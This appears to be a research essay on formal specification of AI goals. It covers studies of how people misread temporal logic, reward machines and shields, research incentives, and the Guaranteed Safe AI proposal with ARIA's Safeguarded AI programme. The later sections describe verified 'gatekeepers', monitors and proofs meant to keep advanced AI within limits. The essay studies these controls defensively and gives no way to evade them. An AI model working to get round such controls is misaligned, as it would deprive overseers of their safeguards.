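| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
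| 29 researchers with some knowledge of LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 people reached through a temporal logic symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 22 students on a course that uses temporal logic | 16% | 21% |
| 31 students who had only a textbook | 48% | 66% |

Writing, which is what a designer has to do, was harder than reading in every group. The two studies used different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. Some of the symposium's attendees also rushed through the survey in 15 minutes. Practice seems to help a great deal. The 22 students had just had lectures on both logics and had already done a homework on LTL, in which 92 per cent of their answers were correct.

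The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose a robot must keep its gripper level whenever it holds a cup. The correct formula is G(cup → level), where G means "always". Without the G, the formula constrains only the first step, so a robot that starts with an empty gripper satisfies it even if it later tips every cup it picks up. The 57 students made this kind of mistake in 47 of their 285 formulas. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor in which it was also the most common error. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's multiple-choice questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong.

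When reading formulas, many people misunderstood "until", thinking that "red until blue" allows the red light to stay on forever without the blue one coming on. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud made this mistake. The "weak until" operator in the travel rules for language-model agents does have that meaning.

### A misreading worked through

One of the questions asked for a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". A common answer was

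F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

or "eventually, red is on and from the next step it is never on again". Suppose the light is on at steps 1 and 3 and off at all other times.

| Step | Light | Is red on now and never again? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | no, it comes on again at step 3 |
| 2 | off | no |
| 3 | on | yes |
| 4 and later | off | no |

"Eventually" needs only one "yes", so the formula accepts this run although the light is on twice. People who write it seem to expect "eventually" to pick out the first time the light comes on. Under that reading the formula would test only step 1 and reject the run. A correct version forbids red before the chosen step as well as after it:

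¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

Four formulas from the 29 researchers contained this error, as did answers from twelve students in the second round and three in the fourth. Greenman and colleagues found it in another 14 people in the later surveys, including some from the symposium. If "red" stood for "the robot gives the patient a pill", a robot that gave five pills and then stopped would satisfy the faulty formula, so training on that formula would not teach the robot to stop at one.

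### Judging what a specification lets a robot do

A person who approves a specification has to consider every behaviour it allows. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme would need such audits for much larger specifications. Siu and colleagues tested how well people can audit specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with numerical measurements and time windows. An STL formula can require, for example, that a robot's speed stay below 2 metres per second for the next ten seconds.

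Their 62 participants were mostly from the general public, with some from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a stationary red opponent. For each situation, participants read a specification and chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies it wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it.

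Participants got 45 per cent right on average. Half of the specifications in the full set guaranteed a win, so a person who always gave that answer would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to give that answer, and they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety review, wrongly judging that a specification guarantees a win is the more dangerous error, because it lets a faulty specification through.

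The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident in their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong.

In a follow-up study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the results by having people work through examples. Two of the three groups had to draw runs that satisfied the specification before they answered. They needed three winning runs to call the specification safe, or one losing run to call it faulty. In one of these groups, software checked each run against the specification.

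| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with automatic checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The experiment had 55 participants. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. In the group without checks, 34 per cent of the runs that participants drew broke the specification they were meant to follow. Three winning runs are poor evidence that every run wins. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. A program computes a shield in the same way.

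A program could have answered these questions exactly, since "winning" had a formal definition. Hurley and colleagues chose a simple goal so that they could score the answers. They point out that real intentions, such as watching out for nearby cyclists, are much harder to define, and that in such cases a person has to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable.

### Patterns and restricted English

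One remedy is to have people fill in specification patterns instead of writing formulas from scratch. A pattern is a template for a common requirement, with blanks for the facts. The "response" pattern reads "if R holds, then S eventually holds", and software turns it into G(R → F S). The template supplies the "always" (G) that people tend to forget. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment in which 215 participants wrote more correct specifications with patterns than in LTL or in a language for monitoring streams of events.

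Patterns written as English sentences are easy to read, but people sometimes misunderstand them. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested 17 sentence patterns from a language that engineers in the car industry use to write requirements. Participants saw a sentence and a timing diagram and decided whether the diagram satisfied the sentence. The 26 people without training in the language got 75 per cent of the 68 questions right, and the 10 with training got 79 per cent. Scores correlated clearly with experience in formal logic (0.65), but not with experience in requirements engineering.

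Accuracy was 99 per cent for the pattern "it is always the case that R holds" but only 53 per cent for one about what must happen after a signal has been on for at most a certain time. Many of the diagrams were designed to test ambiguous phrases, so accuracy in everyday use is probably higher.

The language's designers had also made a mistake. In "R holds after at most 2 seconds", R must stay true from then on. If the sentence begins with a condition, as in "if Q holds, then R holds after at most 2 seconds", R needs to hold only briefly. Henkel and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to an oversight when the language was extended. Restricted English removes the notation, but readers still interpret the words by their ordinary meanings.

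### Formulas drafted by language models

Language models can draft temporal formulas, as they can reward machines, so a designer may no longer need to write any. However, the English instruction may not settle which formula is right. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on misconceptions about LTL, compare two uses of "until":

- A robot has to stay in its dock until it has finished charging.
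- A robot has to keep its motor running until it arrives.

In the first, the robot may stay in the dock after it has charged. In the second, most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival. The formula *motor_on* U *destination* doesn't require this, so the translator has to understand what the speaker wants and add it.

Asking the user to approve the finished formula is a weak safeguard. Prasad, Austen and colleagues argue that laziness and too much trust in automation will lead people to confirm it without real thought, as already happens with security warnings. Their tool, PICK, asks about concrete runs instead. It works as follows:

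1. A language model proposes several formulas for the same instruction.
2. The tool takes two of them and generates runs that satisfy one but not the other.
3. The user says whether each run matches what they meant, and the tool discards formulas that disagree with the user's answers.
4. The process continues until one formula is left, or none, in which case the tool reports a problem.

For the red light, PICK could show the run from the table above. A user who rejects that run eliminates the faulty formula without reading it. The talk reports a study of people with almost no knowledge of LTL, with candidate formulas taken from the earlier surveys. The median user judged 8 runs when there were 3 candidates and 13 when there were 9. Prasad and colleagues found that showing users runs worked significantly better than showing them the formulas.

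The user still has to judge the runs. This is easy with three lights, but a run of a real robot may involve dozens of facts over hundreds of steps. If every candidate fails to forbid spilling the coffee, the user will discover this only if one of the runs includes a spill. Because the runs are sequences of labels, a user who approves "the robot holds the cup" has not checked whether the camera can detect it.

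Automatic refinement addresses a different problem, a specification that is correct but too coarse to learn from. The program by Ambadkar and colleagues, AutoSpec, divides the task into a graph of subtasks, as DiRL does, and looks for those at which the trained agent fails too often. It then tries four changes in turn:

- It narrows the target region to the part the agent has managed to reach, and adds places where the agent got into trouble to the forbidden region.
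- It adds an intermediate goal.
- It removes starting positions from which the agent failed.
- It adds another route to the target.

Ambadkar and colleagues proved that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original one. The user therefore doesn't have to check each refinement for new loopholes. But the proof assumes the original is correct, so if the original allows the robot to give five pills, the refined version may too.

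### How this compares with writing rewards

People also make serious mistakes with numerical rewards. In Booth and colleagues' study, about half of the participants failed to specify one simple task, even though they could train agents and watch the results. The LTL figures count formulas rather than people, and participants wrote those formulas without any way to test them. None of the temporal logic experiments asked people to write rewards for the same tasks, so they can't show whether formulas or rewards are easier to get right.

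Formulas do have an advantage over rewards when someone checks them. A run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, whatever other runs are possible and whichever algorithm or discount factor the team uses. To check a reward, someone has to compare the total reward that different behaviours receive. The patched reward in the office example looks reasonable until someone compares a correct delivery with stepping on and off the coffee cell forever. Muslimani and colleagues' score helps with such comparisons, but the person still has to think of the behaviours to compare. Given two candidate formulas, a program can find a run that satisfies one but not the other.

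These errors probably explain little of the preference for numerical rewards. Reward designers already tolerate frequent errors in their reward functions, and people who misread a formula often don't notice. The effort of learning the notation is more likely to deter designers. A programmer can write a weighted sum right away, while students who had only a textbook got two thirds of their formulas wrong.

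## Venues, funding and software in the two research communities

Designers who dislike temporal logic notation might still use temporal logic if a textbook taught the notation or a standard library hid it. Citations, conference programmes and software show roughly how rarely that happens. They also show that the two communities want different things from a paper, which may partly explain why formal specification is neglected.

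### Citations and conference papers

In December 2025, the index Scinapse listed 321 citations for the shielding paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, which AAAI published in April 2018. That is about 42 a year, more than most papers ever get. The first reward machine paper, also from 2018, has hundreds of citations. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on human preferences has thousands, and the paper that introduced the learning algorithm PPO has tens of thousands. Only the 321 is a dated count from a single index; the other figures are orders of magnitude. Indexes can differ by a factor of two on the same paper, but the counts for the shielding and PPO papers differ by far more.

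In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest, a service that ranks papers by influence, placed the paper by Christiano and colleagues 15th among NeurIPS 2017 papers. The comparison with PPO is a little unfair, since researchers cite PPO whenever they train something with it. But citation counts are informative for the same reason, because they partly measure use, and few people have used a shield.

Nobody seems to have counted papers on formal specification by venue. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) puts the number of papers NeurIPS accepts at about 4,500 a year, up from fewer than 100 in 1987. Even 45 papers on reward machines, temporal logic and shields would be only 1 per cent of the programme.

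The work is also scattered across venues and fields. The reference list of *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) includes reward machine papers from NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI, a planning conference and a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) also draws on control theory, robotics and software engineering. A machine learning researcher who follows only the field's three main conferences will miss much of this work.

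### The textbook and the libraries

The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Its second edition, published in 2018, has a section on designing reward signals that covers shaping, imitation and inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour, but not temporal logic or automata. The edition came out too early to cover reward machines, but long after Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's work on history-dependent rewards.

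Most reinforcement learning software follows Gym, an interface that OpenAI released in 2016. At each step the environment returns an observation, a single number as the reward, flags showing whether the episode has ended, and a dictionary for anything else. The interface has no standard place for labels or a formula. A programmer can get around this with a wrapper, a short program between the environment and the agent that runs the automaton and adds its state to the observation.

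However, the wrapper doesn't provide the main speed-up, which comes from CRM's artificial records. Those records don't suit PPO, which learns only from the agent's own recent behaviour, so a team that uses PPO gets only the memory. Shields are a better fit, since Könighofer and colleagues point out that PPO and deep Q-learning both have masked versions. An add-on package for the popular library Stable-Baselines3 includes masked PPO, but the user still has to compute the shield.

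Stable-Baselines3 itself has no reward machines or temporal logic objectives. Researchers have written separate tools for these. Toro Icarte and colleagues released code that works with Gym. Ambadkar and colleagues cite LCRL, a 2022 tool for learning from temporal logic, and Adalat and Belardinelli cite another framework, RMLGym. A newcomer has to choose between research projects that don't share a format.

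Automatic checkers for language models required no formal specification tools, because a test suite returns a number and the training libraries already accept any function that returns one as a reward.

### What each community accepts as a result

In the abstract of the 2018 reward machine paper, Icarte and colleagues mention QRM's convergence guarantee before their experiments. The shielding abstract says the method enforces temporal logic properties and discusses what a shield must do to preserve the learner's convergence guarantees. In their teaching slides, Alechina and Logan write that a declarative specification "guarantees" that the policy conforms to it and "may" make learning more efficient. The first claim is too strong for a policy stored in a neural network, but the order of the claims shows that researchers in this tradition care most about guarantees.

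PPO's history shows the opposite preference. Its predecessor, TRPO, grew out of a proof that sufficiently cautious updates never make a policy worse, although the practical version only approximates the procedure in the proof. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) replaced TRPO's constraint with a simpler rule in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

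where A estimates how much better an action turned out than expected, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. "Clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, if a good action had a probability of 0.10, the objective improves until that probability reaches 0.12 and then stops improving, so the update has no reason to go further. The rule takes a few lines of code and has no comparable proof behind it. The abstract argues from results on simulated robots and Atari games, and from simplicity. OpenAI made PPO its default algorithm because of its "ease of use and good performance".

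Research on the values expressed in machine learning papers is consistent with this. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a study that coded more than 3,500 sentences for such values, from 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Two people coded 40 per cent of the papers, with an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87 per cent of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites the study's 2021 version.

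There is no comparable figure for formal methods conferences, whose authors surely value performance too. A fair test would code both sets of papers the same way. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) offers a suitable scheme of ten values, which separates performance from understanding and theoretical grounding.

Reviewers may prefer performance scores partly because they are easy to judge. *Position* (2024), a paper in favour of publishing negative results, argues that conferences ask reviewers to weigh novelty and significance, but that better performance is easier to assess than either. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who think that when high-status publication depends on record accuracy, the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods. They partly blame narrow benchmarks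 for the rapid decline of support vector machines, Bayesian networks and other approaches after about 2014. Deep learning also worked better on many problems, so researchers may have dropped the other approaches because they gained less from them.

### Who paid, and for what

The US defence research agency DARPA has funded both traditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits it with establishing the Common Task Framework, in which research groups compete for the best score on the same well-defined problem. DARPA was one of the main funders of early AI and had the authority to make this the norm, which helped move the field from symbolic AI towards machine learning. It therefore helped create the standard of evidence that work on formal specification later struggled to meet.

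In 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to develop ways of providing continual evidence that vehicles and other machines with learned components were safe, both before and during operation. The US Air Force Research Laboratory managed many of the contracts, and the group that developed SPECTRL and DiRL was among the recipients.

Civilian funders paid for more basic research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $10 million in 2012 to ExCAPE, a five-year project led by Rajeev Alur on generating programs from specifications. In 2023 it awarded $10.9 million for research on safe learning-enabled systems, with support from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The European Research Council, which lets researchers propose their own topics, funded WhiteMech, a project on agents that program themselves in ways people can understand, led by Giuseppe De Giacomo, who had worked on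 rewards in temporal logic. It also funded DEUCE, a project on verification and learning under uncertainty led by Nils Jansen, who had worked on shields.

Industrial budgets were much larger. In 2018 DeepMind, then the company most closely associated with reinforcement learning, lost about £470 million, roughly sixty times ExCAPE's entire grant. Neither figure shows how much was spent on studying how agents are given their goals. DeepMind's covers the whole company, which aimed to build general-purpose learning systems and used games to measure progress, and ExCAPE was mostly about ordinary software. There seems to be no public total for either kind of reinforcement learning research.

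The difference in scale helps to explain why mainstream methods got better software and larger experiments, but not why companies chose to spend their money that way. Some of these companies do pay for formal specification outside reinforcement learning. Amazon engineers reported in 2015 that they used TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic, to find subtle design errors in the company's cloud services. The effort was worthwhile because an error in a storage system can destroy customers' data.

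### Incentives or small gains

The incentive explanation is that researchers neglected useful methods because their field rewards scores on familiar tasks. The rival explanation, which makes different predictions, is that they passed over these methods because the gains did not justify the work.

| Evidence | If incentives were the cause | If small gains were the cause | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
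| Reviews of rejected papers | Reviewers ask for scores on standard tasks | Reviewers object to toy problems or the cost of labels | ICLR publishes its reviews, but nobody seems to have analysed them for this |
| Experience of practitioners | Few have tried the methods | Many have tried and dropped them | No survey |
| Companies that don't need publications | They adopt methods that academics neglect | They neglect them too | Mostly neglect, with little explanation |
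| Formulas and hand-written rewards compared with equal effort on a realistic task | Formulas do clearly better | They do about as well | Small experiments, mostly by the methods' developers |

Companies have also neglected formal reward specification, which favours the rival explanation that it offered too little practical benefit. A robotics firm does not need to satisfy peer reviewers, and it would save money by using a method that cut months of reward tuning. But companies hire from the same research community and use the same libraries, so their neglect is only partly independent evidence. The rapid spread of verifiable rewards is stronger evidence, because a field that rejected formal goals on principle would not have adopted exact checkers so readily.

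PPO also shows that a method can spread without conference acceptance. Schulman and colleagues released it as a preprint and never published a conference or journal version. Reward machines had conference acceptance from the start but did not spread in the same way.

Booth and colleagues, by contrast, remark that reward machines are "taboo". If many researchers feel that way, they may never have found out how large the gains are. An inexpensive survey could settle this by asking practitioners whether they have heard of reward machines, whether they have tried them and, if they stopped using them, why.

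The two explanations also overlap, because researchers use their field's benchmarks to judge what counts as a gain. The shielded Atari agents show almost no benefit when judged by game score, but they may offer a large one to an engineer who has to certify a machine.

The effort that formal reward specification required, relative to its benefits, seems to be the better explanation for everyday practice. Incentives probably did more to keep that effort high. Building reliable detectors, a shared file format or a well-maintained library is slow and produces neither a theorem nor a record score, so researchers in both communities had little reason to do it.

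### Signs of convergence since 2025

Some recent work connects the two communities. Manganaris and colleagues published their 2026 survey of formal methods for learned robot policies in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a mainstream journal. They wrote it to introduce robotics researchers to the field, and to their knowledge no earlier survey had covered both training neural-network policies with formal methods and verifying them afterwards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) cites a 2025 TMLR paper on learning reward machines from a partly observed policy. Könighofer and colleagues' article on shields appeared in the general computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025. The software is also converging, and Parac and colleagues cite Stable-Baselines3 in their 2026 paper on noisy reward machines.

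TMLR asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested. The paper doesn't need a record benchmark score, and reviewers don't have to judge it important. If the demand for high scores had been keeping formal specification out of other venues, we would expect it to appear first in a journal with these rules. Evidence that more teams are using the methods would have to come from the software they train with, not from publication in TMLR.

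## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

In May 2024, 17 researchers proposed using formal specification to control AI systems far more capable than the robots in the earlier studies. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), describes a family of approaches in which a program has to show that a system's risk of causing a specified harm is below a set limit. Three months earlier, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, had published a plan to build such safeguards. It has since cancelled large parts of that plan, mainly because AI progressed faster than it expected. The same progress has made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce, which helps the proposal, but it doesn't provide the model of the world that every guarantee would depend on.

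### Three components and their levels

Companies mostly check a new AI model by testing it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. In one of their examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. The result may also stop holding if other drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

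Their alternative has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The MDP of the office grid is a very small example.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A safety specification can be a temporal logic formula or a reward function whose total reward has an upper limit. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unlimited rewards so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and then have no reason to keep optimizing.

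They rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table shortens their three scales.

| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned causal models, tested against models people have written; 3: causal models that experts fully audit | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
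| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formulas for limited properties; 4: formulas that use neural networks to recognise concepts; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1–3: tests; 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: a known limit on what a finite search has missed; 9: a proven bound on the probability of failure; 10: a proof that people can read and check |

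On the specification scale, human comparisons of a language model's answers are at level 1, a judge model with a written rubric is at level 2, and a temporal formula whose labelling function is a neural network is at level 4. On the verifier scale, Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above, which excludes test suites of any size.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's original plan, gives a sample specification of harm. In simplified notation, it requires

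P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and the same person is unharmed if it does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The world model simulates each possible future twice with the same chance events, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. If a power cut injures someone in both versions, the formula doesn't attribute the injury to the AI. Oddly, if a grid controller saves a hundred people and injures one other person, the formula counts that future as one where the AI caused harm, just as it would if the controller had injured a thousand. A designer who wants to treat these cases differently needs a more detailed formula.

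A verifier can sometimes prove a bound like this without examining every state. Dalrymple lists several suitable tools, including supermartingales. In its simplest form, a supermartingale used this way is a function V that is at least 0 in every state, at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start.

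Suppose a drone is d cells from a wall. At each step it moves one cell away with probability 0.9, and a gust pushes it one cell closer with probability 0.1. The function V(d) = (1/9)ᵈ works, because

0.9 × (1/9)ᵈ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/9)ᵈ

If the drone starts five cells away, its chance of ever hitting the wall is at most (1/9)⁵, or about 0.0017 per cent. The proof covers infinitely many positions and holds for any length of time.

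Nobody could write such a function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid. The programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, proposes training another neural network to find the function. A small, trusted program would then check the function, which takes far less work than finding it.

### A self-driving car as an example

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from translating code between programming languages to stabilising the climate. Their self-driving car example is close to problems that reinforcement learning researchers already study.

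The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule can take a different form, such as a temporal logic formula, an automaton, a cost function or a limit on a probability. A designer could rank "do not hit anyone" above "stay in the lane", so the car would leave its lane to avoid a pedestrian. The world model covers a set of driving scenarios, including the road, the weather, the car's components and how other people may behave. Experts write part of the model, and the rest comes from data.

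Suppose the model for a dry motorway assumes that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. From 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), it stops in 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 metres. A verifier can then prove that a car which starts braking 80 metres from a stationary obstacle won't hit it. On a wet road the same car might manage only 4 metres per second squared and need about 112 metres. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't apply to the wet road because it assumes dry-road braking.

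The design therefore includes monitors that check the model's assumptions while the car is driving. If the wheels begin to slip, a backup system takes over. It has a shorter list of rules, assumes less about the road, and might slow the car and stop at the roadside. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

They also show how doubts about the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that always satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it for n steps in reality with probability at least

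(1 − ε)ⁿ

At ten steps per second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. With ε at one in a million, the bound is about 96.5 per cent, which leaves a 3.5 per cent chance per hour that the guarantee fails. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require an ε of about 3 in 100 billion. To confirm this figure with 95 per cent confidence by driving, a team would need about three million hours without such an error, so the guarantee would depend on the kind of testing it was supposed to improve on.

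### Links with formal methods for reinforcement learning

Three of the paper's authors had already worked on methods from earlier sections. Alessandro Abate helped develop logically constrained reinforcement learning and later *DeepLTL*. Sanjit Seshia co-wrote the 2014 paper by Sadigh and colleagues on rewards from temporal formulas. Joar Skalse, one of the two lead authors, had helped compare 17 ways of stating an agent's objective. The other authors include Joseph Halpern, who has worked on formal definitions of harm and causation, and Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who are well known for warning about advanced AI.

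The design resembles a shield on a much larger scale, since no output reaches the outside world unless it passes the verifier's check. Shields already become hard to compute when a model has too many states. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to avoid exhaustive search by having AI systems help write compact models and find proofs about them.

ARIA has funded some of the theory, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects. Abate leads one on certifying AI agents. Mirco Giacobbe, who led the study of shields for Atari games, has another on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. Many of the rest use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together, to combine different kinds of models.

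### How ARIA's programme changed

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI operate only within agreed limits. General AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Reinforcement learning would then turn a powerful model into a controller that was easier to verify. Another model would search for a proof, and a small verified program would check the proof before anyone deployed the controller.

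Dalrymple designed the programme to refute three claims, and gave each its own technical area:

- Nobody can write a formal specification of real-world safety (tooling).
- Even with such a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive (machine learning).
- Even if such systems existed, nobody would use them (applications).

He also wanted governments and companies to agree to use the most capable AI only inside verified systems until the world had defences against rogue AI. He thought they might do so if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and verified systems could meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

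The programme's budget was £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, £18 million of this would go to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning work. ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the award before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The latest general models had all been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the skills the programme needed would soon arrive "by default". He therefore expected a specialised team to add little, and had already concluded that he would probably reject every proposal.

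ARIA then reviewed the applications area. It let the first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, but cancelled a planned second round on physical systems. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. Rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available", and a gatekeeper does little to contain a dangerous capability that anyone can get elsewhere.

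Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became its director. In her May 2026 plan, she wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had "become less likely". The programme now aims instead to make society more resilient, and the £18 million has gone into tooling. ARIA is paying for software that lets many AI agents write and check formal models in parallel, and for ways to help people review what the agents produce.

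The first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the public internet. By December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system to test it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

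ARIA dropped the machine learning work because it expected AI companies to produce most of the necessary skills anyway, not because an experiment had failed. However, that work was the part of the programme closest to reinforcement learning, and it would have tested whether a learned controller with a proven safety bound could outperform one without a proof. Building a verified firewall can't test this. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, so ARIA may still return to the question.

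### The falling cost of proofs about software

seL4, a small operating system kernel, is the usual example of how much work verification used to take. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In a project funded by DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security experts, including on a crewed helicopter. But few organisations could afford that much work for so little code.

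In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would change this. He pointed out in *Prediction* (2025) that a language model does no damage by inventing a false proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Evidence for his prediction came in September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) that its model Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, largely on its own.

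A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. The two companies started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a formal statement that the program finishes normally on every input below 64 megabytes, and Claude then wrote the proof.

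The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proofs total about 180 million lines. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in a widely used library for reading XML files.

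The comparison with 20 person-years is not quite fair, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. These proofs mostly show that programs do not crash or misuse memory, so a library could have such a proof and still return wrong answers.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) later reported proofs of stronger properties, for the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read older messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves.

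A reviewer therefore needs to read only about 0.4 per cent of the material, but must read it very carefully. Chaudhuri and colleagues still had people guide the agent that wrote the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see the same shift at Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. They write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

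### Why a software proof does not certify a learned agent

A verifier can prove that the software running a neural network never crashes, but this doesn't show that the network makes good decisions. The instructions a verifier examines determine what an ordinary program does, whereas a neural network's instructions are mostly multiplications and additions, and its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers.

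A verifier can also prove properties of the network itself. For example, it might prove that a car's network always brakes when the distance reading is below 20 metres. The proof holds for every possible reading, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian 15 metres away if the sensor reports 60 metres in fog. Dalrymple writes in the original plan that rules about inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, but that physical safety requires a model of what happens outside the system.

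For software, most of that model already exists. The proofs for the 123 libraries use a description of RISC-V, a type of processor, and chip makers design their products to follow that description. The chips don't match it perfectly, though. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Pedestrians and the weather weren't built to a specification, so researchers have to infer how they behave from observations.

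As with a shield, a wrong gust rate undermines the drone's guarantee. If gusts push it towards the wall with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, its chance of ever hitting the wall from five cells away is (0.2/0.8)⁵, or about 10⁻³. That is 58 times the proven bound and about ten times the 10⁻⁴ limit in ARIA's sample specification. A proof checker would still accept the original proof, because it checks only the mathematics and not whether the gust rate is right.

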